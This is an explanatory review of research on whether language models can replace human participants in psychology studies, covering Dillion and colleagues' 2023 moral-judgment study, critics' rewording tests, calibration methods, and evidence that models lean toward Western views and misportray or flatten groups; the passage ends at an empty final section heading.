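# Can language models stand in for human research subjects? Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray and their critics

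## What Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray claimed

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer the way they want. Psychologists learn much of what they know about people from questionnaires, scenarios and tasks. A language model can fill in a questionnaire too, and in the early 2020s some psychologists began to test whether its answers could take the place of a participant's. A model in that role is a stand-in. Much of the dispute over stand-ins is about the difference between replacement, which means drawing conclusions about people from model answers alone, and a supplement, which means using model answers alongside human data or before collecting any.

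In 2023, the psychologists Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray and the computer scientists Niket Tandon and Yuling Gu published a short article, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Dillion and Gray were then at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Tandon and Gu were at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. According to Microsoft Research's profile *Niket Tandon*, his doctoral thesis produced WebChild, a very large database of commonsense facts, and at the Allen Institute he was on the team that built AI to pass science exams. The full analysis behind the article is on his GitHub page.

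### The study

Dillion and colleagues were skeptical at first, since many people thought morality would be especially hard for a language model to capture. They collected 464 short scenarios from five published papers in which participants had judged how moral or immoral an act was. The acts ranged from yelling at a server or stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), and the ratings ran from -4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral).

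The researchers set aside 16 scenarios, with their human ratings, to use as examples for GPT-3.5. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, an online review of such experiments, each prompt contained an instruction, four examples drawn at random from the 16, and then the new scenario. The examples gave the model some evidence of how people use the scale, so the test measured what GPT-3.5 could do with a little human data.

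All 16 came from *Impression formation stimuli* by Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022), who wrote or adapted 160 one-sentence descriptions of behavior and recruited 400 Americans online to rate them. Each sentence received ratings from 100 people.

Across the 464 remaining scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. An older model had reached 0.79 on a cruder task, sorting acts into immoral or not, which puts a murder and a lie in the same category. GPT-3.5 also did better than Delphi, a language model built for moral judgment.

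In a further check on the Mickelberg scenarios, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for each gender and age group. This is somewhat reassuring, but the raters were a convenience sample with an average age of 34, so few can have been past retirement age. The check also doesn't show how closely the model would match the ratings of devout people, poor people or people outside the United States.

The researchers also checked for leakage, the possibility that the scenarios had been in GPT-3.5's training text and that the model was reproducing them from memory. They gave the model the opening words of a scenario and compared its continuation with the real one. The continuations differed, and they concluded that the model had not memorized the items. This is decent evidence against word-for-word recall but weaker evidence against looser familiarity, since one of the five source papers dates from 2015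 and a model can learn the gist of a much-discussed scenario without being able to reproduce its wording. Later researchers addressed the problem by rewording the scenarios.

### What a correlation of averages shows

The number 0.95 is easy to misread. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, a news report from June 2023, put it as responses that "correlated 95%" with human ones, which sounds like agreement 95 times in 100. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever their level. With human averages h and model ratings m, and with a bar marking the mean of each set, the formula is

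r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Suppose people give three acts average ratings of -3, -1 and 2, and a model rates them -4, -2 and 1. The human mean is -2/3 and the model's is -5/3. Subtracting each mean from its own set gives -7/3, -1/3 and 8/3 in both cases, so the correlation, r, is exactly 1 even though the model is one point too harsh on every act. r is also 1 if the model's ratings are double the human averages, such as -4, -2 and 2 against -2, -1 and 1.

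This stretching happens with real models. Matthew Grizzard, whose own earlier scenarios were among the 464, led a study that compared text-davinci-003 and the later GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports high correlations but clear gaps between model and human ratings in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. Across the 60 situations, one model produced only nine distinct scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 distinct values.

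The averages that Mickelberg and colleagues published allow a rough calculation of how well so coarse a rater can do. If we call every statement with an average below -1 "bad", every statement above 1 "good" and the rest "neutral", and score the three groups -3, 3 and 0, the scores correlate with the 160 human averages at 0.96. This figure overstates what a coarse rater would achieve, because the sorting uses the human answers, and the correlation may be lower on the other four sets of scenarios. Still, the statements range from pushing an amputee in front of a train, through buying a loaf of bread, to turning one's home into a shelter for flood victims. On material that varied, a model can get most of the way to 0.95 by sorting acts into bad, neutral and good.

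That is still an achievement for a program, and it has held up with new raters. In a follow-up, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), Dillion, Liu and colleagues, including Tandon and Gray, had 727 Americans rate 72 of the original scenarios along with new ones. On the original scenarios, four models reached correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. This time the researchers also reported mean squared errors, which ranged from 0.53 to 1.56 on those scenarios, equivalent to typical errors of about 0.7 to 1.25 points on the nine-point scale. For comparison, when they split their human raters into random halves, the two halves' averages for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average.

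An average also hides disagreement. If half of a sample rates an act 4 and the other half rates it -4, the mean is 0, the same as for an act that leaves everybody indifferent. Milder cases are easy to find in the Mickelberg data. Cleaning a bookshelf and picking up what had fallen off it had an average rating of 1.00, and forgiving a partner who had been cheating for two years averaged 1.02. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings scatter, was 1.21 for the bookshelf and 1.95 for the forgiveness. A model that rated both acts at 1 would match the averages almost perfectly without showing that people were much more divided over the forgiveness.

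### From expressions to minds

Psychologists want to understand minds, but they can only collect expressions of them, such as words, choices, ratings and behavior. Dillion and colleagues drew a diagram of how a language model fits into this. Human minds produce expressions, developers train a model on a vast stock of them, and the model's "mind" (the quotation marks are theirs) then produces expressions of its own.

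The diagram shows four ways researchers can collect data. They can give people a scenario or a test, as experimental psychologists ordinarily do, or gather what people say unprompted, such as posts on social media. They can also do either with a language model, by giving it the test or by collecting the text it produces across many contexts. In the moral judgment study, the researchers gave the model the test.

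A participant's rating is one step from the mind that produced it, whereas a model's rating is connected to human minds only through the training and whatever selection decided which people's words went into it. Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray described these people as a large but constrained group, and they granted that nobody could explain in any simple way what went on inside a system with more than 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Gray told Axios that the model somehow averages people's responses in a very opaque way, and that "at any stage, there is room for distortion or misrepresentation."

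### Conditions on a stand-in

Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray thought a model's usefulness depended on the topic, the task, the sample and the stage of the research.

Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray expected models to do best on topics where people's judgments depend on explicit features of the situation. Moral scenarios often have such features, such as intentional action, damage and a vulnerable victim, and so do economic games with a clear table of payoffs. They expected models to do worse where intuitions compete, as in some examples from their own data. People judged it wrong for a coach to root for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not rate it as wrong, perhaps because the offense lies in a tension between loyalty and good sportsmanship. GPT-3.5 also rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. These cases are a reason not to read 0.95 as a general score for moral understanding,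 since a few hundred easier items can hide a handful of misses on the hard ones.

Language models suit tedious tasks because they can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. Long surveys wear people out. Mickelberg and colleagues found in pre-testing that participants could tire after 40 statements, so nobody in their study rated all 160. Models are badly suited to studies of behavior, and Dillion and colleagues named littering, gestures, crowds and intimacy as things that still call for people. They noted one apparent exception, a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* reports that 75 of 100 simulated participants went on to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in the original. The simulation reproduced a proportion in text, but the match can't show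 whether it reproduced anything of what kept Milgram's participants giving shocks.

Dillion and colleagues thought that models would be most accurate about Western English speakers in general. They said that models cannot capture people whose cultures are missing from the training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, and cited survey evidence that most models also miss older and highly religious Americans. One proposed remedy is the persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a person of a stated age, gender, nationality or other identity. Using many such prompts to imitate a varied sample is called silicon sampling. Dillion and colleagues mentioned this method but warned that it may still represent some groups less accurately than others. The bibliography dblp, under *Yuling Gu*, lists all four among the creators of the later WorldValuesBench (2024), a dataset for testing models' awareness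 of values across cultures.

Perhaps the most important limit, they wrote, is that any one model can act as only a single participant. It learns from many people but tends to collapse their judgments into one prevailing opinion, so asking it a question 500 times is not equivalent to asking 500 people. Even "participant" seems generous, because the study compared the model's ratings with averages over many raters, and a person who landed near the average on every question would be unusual. In the 2026 follow-up, Dillion and colleagues moved from treating the model as a member of a population to asking it to estimate how that population's answers are distributed.

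### Replacement or supplement

Dillion and colleagues wrote that language models will probably never fully replace human participants. They called their own finding "just one anecdote" and said they had no strong view on how far models make humanlike judgments, in morality or elsewhere.

They recommended using models to supplement human participants, in different ways at different stages of research. Early on, a psychologist could try dozens of half-formed ideas on a model to see which are worth pursuing. Before recruiting anyone, the psychologist could pilot questions on it, for instance to check whether a set of items forms a reliable scale. Once the human data are in, the model's answers could corroborate them.

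These uses carry different risks. If a model misleads a researcher about a pilot item, later human participants can expose the mistake, though a good idea dropped because of the model's output may never be tested. When a model is used to corroborate a finding, no later human study follows to catch the error. The model's output is also less independent than a second human sample, because the model learned from human writing that may already contain the finding or the folk wisdom behind it.

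Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray recommended a broadly Bayesian approach, in which a researcher starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. They wanted model data to make only a small adjustment, though they did not say how small. As an invented example, suppose a psychologist thinks an effect has a 50% chance of existing, and a model's answers show it. If models produce such answers 1.5 times as often when an effect is real as when it is not, the psychologist's belief should rise to 60%. That might justify running the study, but it would not justify skipping it.

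Gray sounded less settled when he spoke to Axios. If a model returns what people would have answered, he asked, "do you need to give it to humans anyway?" His question sums up the case for replacement, but a researcher can check whether the model's answers match people's only by asking some humans. He also expected junior researchers to start using models while senior researchers were still debating the implications. The 2023 article mentions a company, Synthetic Users, that was already offering "synthetic AI participants" for studies and building the infrastructure to replace human ones.

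## Does agreement on known questions carry over to new ones?

Dillion and colleagues could compute a correlation because their 464 scenarios already had human ratings. A stand-in would be most valuable where no ratings exist. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, a short column published in July 2023, Harding, D'Alessandro and two fellow philosophers doubt that psychologists could rely on a model in those cases. They accept that the correlation is impressive but object to the word "replace".

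The critics begin with the three uses that Dillion and colleagues recommended, and argue that in each one the model supplements human participants rather than replacing them. Researchers come up with hypotheses before they recruit participants, so a model that helps with this doesn't replace any. Piloting does involve participants, but one purpose of a pilot is to find out where people misread a question or get stuck, and a model built to process text well won't have trouble in the same places. Corroborating human data requires having that data already.

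The column then considers using a model in place of human participants. Suppose the model captures the prevailing opinion of some population, and a psychologist gives it a moral scenario that nobody has rated. If the answer is surprising, people may really judge the act that way, or the model may have responded to some incidental detail of the prompt, or the scenario may have been too unlike its training data. Harding and colleagues conclude that the psychologist can't tell which without asking people.

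If later studies had confirmed eight of a model's last ten surprising answers, the next one would deserve some belief before anyone checked it. But someone would have had to run those ten studies, on questions that were new to the model, and the record would cover only similar questions. Whether any model has such a record is an empirical matter.

A defender of using models in place of human subjects could claim that a model's answer is at least weak evidence of how people would answer. Harding and colleagues agree. They write that if GPT-4 classes controlled forest burns as morally good, that is a bit of reassurance that some people would too. But a conversation with a colleague can give the same reassurance, and nobody would report it as experimental data.

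Dillion and colleagues had already conceded most of this when they wrote that models would probably never fully replace people and that model data should shift a researcher's beliefs only slightly. The remaining dispute is whether a better-tested model could do more, a possibility their title leaves open. Harding and colleagues also doubt that it could, partly because moral opinion keeps changing.

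### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the agreement extends to new scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 of the original scenarios and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. For example, a person who cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became one who does it "to shave him".

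Because models learn from text as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, Schröder and colleagues expected them to treat similar sequences similarly even when the meanings differ. If so, the new wording should change people's ratings a lot and the models' ratings very little.

They recruited 400 Americans online, of whom 374 passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave the same task to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a relative of the model that Dillion and colleagues used; GPT-4o-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o; Llama-3.1 70b, a Meta model with downloadable weights; and Centaur, a version of Llama that psychologists had trained further on people's choices in experiments. They told both people and models that some behaviors would seem bizarre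 and that these were not errors.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Correlation between the rater's own two sets | Average shift in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

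On the original wording, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.95, the figure from 2023. On the new wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's own average ratings of the old and new wordings correlated at 0.54, so a researcher who reused the old averages to predict the new ones would have done about as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

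One scenario describes a person who works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.6 on average. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", their average fell 3.95 points to -1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's rating only fell from 3.86 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed more on some other items, but still less than people's. People rated setting traps for stray cats at -2.78 and setting traps for rats at 1.24, while GPT-4o-mini went from -3.96 to -1.59. Across all 30 scenarios, the typical gap between the published averages for GPT-4o-mini and people was about 0.9 points for the original wording and 2.8 for the new.

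Few researchers would want to know about an "elderly mosquito" shut out of an elevator, but psychologists often build experiments from pairs like these, two versions of a story that differ in one detail, and treat the difference in ratings as the effect. If the two prisoner scenarios were the conditions of an experiment, the effect would be -3.95 points in people and -0.05 in GPT-4o-mini.

### How much weight the rewording test can bear

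Some of the reworded scenarios are very odd. In one, a man blocks his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, and in another, someone offers to help an elderly neighbor paint his dog. People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios than the originals, with the standard deviation of their ratings averaging about 2.2 points rather than 1.6. But each version had nearly 190 raters, so the averages are still fairly precise, and disagreement can't account for the drop in the correlations.

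People may also have missed some of the changes. In one original scenario, a person helps a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection. In the new version, the person helps him "into" the intersection, yet people still gave this an average rating of 1.76, with a standard deviation of 2.67. Some presumably read it as the original act of kindness. This doesn't excuse the models, because a stand-in is supposed to answer as people do, mistakes included. But a model that was more sensitive to wording wouldn't necessarily be a better stand-in, because it might rate the wheelchair scenario far more harshly than people did. Harding and colleagues raised the same difficulty about pilots.

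The evidence that models react to rewording differently from people is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the GPT models. Schröder and colleagues tested whether each model's ratings of the two wordings correlated more closely than people's did. They clearly did for both GPT models, but for Llama and Centaur the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. With 30 items, a real difference could easily go undetected, so this is not much evidence that these two models react as people do. When the researchers predicted new ratings from old ones, separate lines for people and model fitted better than a shared line for both Llama (p = 0.007) and Centaur (p = 0.003), which suggests that these models do react differently.

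A bigger limitation is that the models are old. The three general-purpose ones date from 2023 and 2024, and as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published the same test on current models. A current model's answers may well reflect the prisoners' guilt. The result is solid evidence about the four models tested and a warning about how much a correlation on old items can hide, but it doesn't show what newer models would do.

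The nearest recent evidence comes from a different kind of test. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a scenario in which a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most of the five models broadly matched people's judgments of which choices showed good character, but they differed from people on motives. People rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more motivated to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of -0.01 on a six-point scale), whereas every model rated the physician who reported it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

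In November 2026, Wu and Shi's *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* reported the same charitable tendency in four Claude models from Anthropic, including Fable 5.1. They also tested Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model from Google, on a story about an insurance employee who learned that colleagues were misleading customers. Gemma had to complete a sentence explaining why he acted as he did. It named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its completions, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair instead left it at 7% or less. So this newer model did respond to a change in meaning, at least when a whole sentence spelled it out. The remaining gap came from people who suspected malice without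 being prompted.

### Predictions of new experiments

Other researchers have tested models on whole experiments, with better results. Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to build a general stand-in. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that its training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, all written in ordinary language. Centaur's makers said it could simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be put into words.

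Some of Centaur's developers have since tested it on a collection three and a half times as large, which they assembled for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). They measured how much probability each model gave to people's actual responses. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur improved on its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, which is real but modest generalization. The improvement didn't extend to the reworded moral scenarios, where Centaur's correlation with people was 0.61 and plain Llama's was 0.64.

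The same study suggests that newer models aren't necessarily better stand-ins. The further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant made models worse at predicting people. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, this decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the raw versions kept improving. Binz and colleagues suggest that assistants learn to give correct answers where people rely on rough rules and make mistakes.

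The best evidence that models can handle new questions comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different groups different texts and compare their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments of this kind, all with nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects and 105,165 participants, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

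Memorization can't easily explain the correlation, which stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. The team later added 15 very large studies that each compared many treatments. Correlations were lower for these studies, though comparable with those of pooled expert forecasters.

One model's good record is little evidence that another will do well. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, those of 119 experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at 0.07. A model that does well on one task may also do poorly on another. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language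 model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reran well-known psychology studies on text-davinci-003, the model behind the 0.95 correlation. The model reproduced the original result in only three of the eight studies that could be analyzed. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report from September, found that AI survey samples replicate public opinion poorly.

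GPT-4's 0.85 is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o-mini's failure to react to "rightfully". GPT-4 may be more sensitive to wording than the smaller model. The texts in survey experiments may also differ from each other more visibly than sentences that researchers designed to look alike. Running the same models on both kinds of material would help decide between these explanations.

Some critics think no such test would be enough. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, whose paper *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns psychologists about several traps, hold that AI systems are not minds and can never come close to human cognition. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest compares the models to tide tables, which predicted high water long before anyone could explain it. She is right that predicting something doesn't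 amount to having a theory of it, but sailors still did well to use the tables. A psychologist who only wants to know which of two messages will persuade more people also needs only a prediction.

### Checking a model against a human subsample

Much of the case for stand-ins is that a model matched people in some studies, so researchers can use it in others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why a partial match is weak support. If the studies used for the check were in the model's training text and the new ones were not, the match will overstate how well the model does on the new ones. They cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested scenarios that were new to the model.

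Even without leakage, errors that cancel out on average can distort a result if they are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose supporters of party A would give $1 more to a charity than supporters of party B, and a model guesses $2 too high for A's supporters and $2 too low for B's. With equal numbers of each, the model's average donation is right, but its gap between the parties is $5 instead of $1. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%.

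They worry less about using models to choose which studies to run, but still see a risk of false leads. In a replication of 156 experiments by Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. These are the highest figures across several models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Still, a model with both rates would show an effect about equally often whether or not people had shown one. A Bayesian researcher should then barely change their beliefs based on its results, and even the small adjustment that Dillion and colleagues recommended would be too large.

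For studies meant to establish a finding, Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration. The researcher puts some of the questions to both people and the model, measures the model's error on that overlap, and uses it to correct the rest. For an average, one version of the formula is

estimate = H - λ(M₁ - M₂)

Here H is people's average on the overlap, M₁ is the model's average on the same cases, and M₂ is the model's average on a much larger set that no person has answered. Suppose H is 1.9, M₁ is 2.6 and M₂ is 2.8. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 1.9 - (2.6 - 2.8) = 2.1. The model's average is 0.7 points too high on the overlap, but this doesn't distort the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between the model's two averages. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the model's answers carry no information about people's, the best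 λ is 0 and the estimate is just the human average.

So far the gains have been small. In one application to moral dilemmas, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 model predictions, and the result was at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone, an improvement of about 13%. Hullman and colleagues expect better models and methods to help, but point out that people's answers are partly unpredictable. A researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the model's error reliably may also be able to answer the question from those data alone.

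Calibration also requires the overlap to represent the questions and people the researcher wants to learn about. In the prisoner scenario, for example, someone who checked GPT-4o-mini only on the original wording would find its rating 1.26 points too high. Subtracting 1.26 from its rating of 3.81 for the "rightfully convicted" version gives 2.55, but the people who read that version rated it -1.35.

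## Whose judgments does a model reproduce?

People disagree about morals and politics, so a model that matches the average answer will match some people better than others. It can go wrong in three ways, which call for different remedies. It can lean toward the views of some populations, such as Americans or college graduates. It can misportray a group by giving answers closer to what outsiders say about the group than to what its members say. It can also flatten a group by showing less variety than its members do. For example, a model that always gave the average Nigerian answer would not lean against Nigerians, but it would flatten them.

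Dillion and colleagues acknowledged the lean and the flattening in 2023. Their evidence came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). In that paper, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of Americans as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. The nine included text-davinci-003, which Dillion and colleagues used for their moral scenarios.

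For each question, Santurkar and colleagues scored the match between a model's spread of answers and a group's as

match = 1 - W/(N - 1)

Here N is the number of answer choices, and W is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four choices. If a model always gives the most popular answer, W is 1 and the match is 0.67. If it spreads its answers evenly over all four, W is 0.5 and the match is 0.83, although its answers then contain no information about the group.

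Text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with very conservative Americans and 0.72 with liberals. Ada, an older OpenAI model with no training beyond predicting internet text, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 across the political spectrum. So text-davinci-003 leaned liberal, but it matched even liberals less well than ada did. It probably scored lower because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. It reproduced the most common views of liberals and moderates without the disagreement among them.

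All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were over 65. That may have worsened the match, but it can't explain the poor match with ada, which wasn't trained on such ratings.

Persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, are the obvious remedy when it favors some groups' opinions, and silicon sampling is based on them. Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of persona prompt for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and kept whichever worked best. Most models matched the groups' opinions slightly better, but the improvement was usually similar for every group, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

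### One set of answers for every group

Dillion and colleagues had some evidence on the other side. On the Mickelberg scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated above 0.93 with those of each gender and age group. But the researchers apparently compared the same set of ratings with every group, since the project page, *gpt as participant*, lists only one GPT-3.5 rating per scenario and the prompt mentions neither age nor gender. The correlations therefore probably don't show that the model could judge as a young woman or an older man would.

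One set of answers can match several groups when the groups largely agree. Suppose younger people rate four acts -3, -1, 1 and 3, and older people rate them -3, 1, -1 and 3. The two groups take opposite sides on the middle two acts. A model that rates the acts -3, 0, 0 and 3 correlates with both groups at 0.95, but no one could tell from its answers that the groups disagree.

If one set of ratings correlates at r with the ratings of each of two groups, the two groups' ratings must correlate with each other at 2r² - 1 or more, which is 0.73 when r is 0.93. So the check shows that men and women, and younger and older raters, broadly agreed about these scenarios. This is unsurprising, since the scenarios include putting broken glass in children's cereal and saving a drowning friend.

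To test whether a model can tell groups apart, a researcher would have to prompt it separately for each group and compare the differences. In the example, subtracting younger people's ratings from older people's gives 0, 2, -2 and 0. A model that gives the same answers for every group predicts a difference of 0 on every act.

### Distance from the United States

All of these comparisons are between Americans. Later in 2023, Atari, Xue and colleagues objected in *Which Humans?* to claims that models answer like "humans" that don't specify which humans. Most psychology participants have come from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies, which are psychologically unusual. Atari and colleagues cite Dillion and colleagues as social scientists who argue that models could replace participants, which is a little unfair given the limits Dillion and colleagues set.

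Atari and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family, trust and politics. They asked GPT each survey question 1,000 times and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data. For each nation, they correlated people's average answers with GPT's. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, this correlation fell as the distance grew (r = -0.70). GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

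They found the same lean in a word-grouping task. A person asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" go together can pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, or hair with shampoo, because people wash hair with shampoo. People in WEIRD societies choose the category pairing more often. Across 20 such sets of words, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Since the task doesn't involve opinions, caution about controversial topics can't explain this result, though a model that has learned to give textbook answers might also favor categories.

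A rival reading is that models have idiosyncratic patterns that match no group. Atari and colleagues' own analysis provides some support for this, since GPT was an outlier from every nation on two of the main dimensions along which survey answers varied. The United States can therefore be the nation most similar to GPT and still differ from it substantially. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested also combined views in odd ways. For example, text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but sided with conservatives on religion. In the 2023 moral data, GPT-3.5 rated refusing to stand for the pledge of allegiance more favorably than people did (0.45 versus -1.13), but rated burning an American flag at a protest much more harshly (-3.45 versus -1.73).

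The two readings are compatible, since a model's errors can lean Western without its answers matching those of any Western population. Estimates of where models' answers fall culturally also vary. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places the answers models give as a "typical person" in Catholic Europe, whereas Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, place those of five OpenAI models nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

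Researchers also dispute the cause of the lean. Atari and colleagues think it most likely comes from training text written by people in WEIRD societies. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) replicates the lean but attributes it more to the usual test, ten survey questions in English. Its evidence is that AceGPT-7B, which developers adapted for Arabic, is no closer to Arab values, and that three Chinese Qwen2.5 models fall in the same half of the cultural map as the American ones. The ten questions can't be the whole explanation, because Atari and colleagues found the lean with 262 variables, but the use of English might matter a good deal. Either way, a psychologist who gives a model an English questionnaire will get the lean.

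### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues tested a simple remedy. Their paper now covers models up to GPT-4o, from May 2024. They first asked each model to answer as an average human being, then as someone born and living in a particular country, for 107 countries and territories. They scored the answers by the distance between the model and the country's real population on a two-dimensional map of cultural values.

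Naming the country brought the answers closer for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Without any instruction, GPT-4o's answers had nearly matched those of Finns. Telling it to be Finnish made the match much worse, which a researcher with no Finnish data could not have known.

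Newer models still have this lean. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares survey values from ten countries with how Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini respond to ten personal dilemmas. On average, the models' responses were more individualist than the survey values, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan they were less individualist, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes of the Japanese. If that is right, the error for Japan is misportrayal, since the models reproduced an image that the survey doesn't support.

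### Outsiders' views of a group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why persona prompts may produce such errors. A blind woman who writes a post about immigration probably doesn't mention that she is blind, so a model trained on the post can't connect her opinion with blindness. The words "blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, and sighted people may have written much of it. A persona prompt contains those words, so the model continues as such text usually does. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, its answer mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

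They tested the idea with 3,200 participants and four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small models with downloadable weights. The study covered 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Participants answered in their own words, some as members of a group and some imitating a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then prompted the models to answer as members, and used six measures of wording and meaning to see whether the models' answers were closer to those of the real members or the imitators.

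One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. The pattern was weaker on political questions, at 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 15 for White people. Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

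So misportrayal affects some groups and questions much more than others. The result for White people is the most informative, because there is presumably no shortage of text by White Americans. But White people seldom mention being White, and text that does mention it often comes from others. This supports the explanation that missing labels cause the misportrayal, at least for that group, and suggests that more text alone wouldn't fix it.

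If so, a prompt should work better with a name, which accompanies online text more often than a racial label does. When Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers for Black men and Black women usually moved closer to those of real members of these groups, but did not fully match them. The change helped less for White men and women, and it can't help with a disability, which a name doesn't reveal.

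### Too little disagreement

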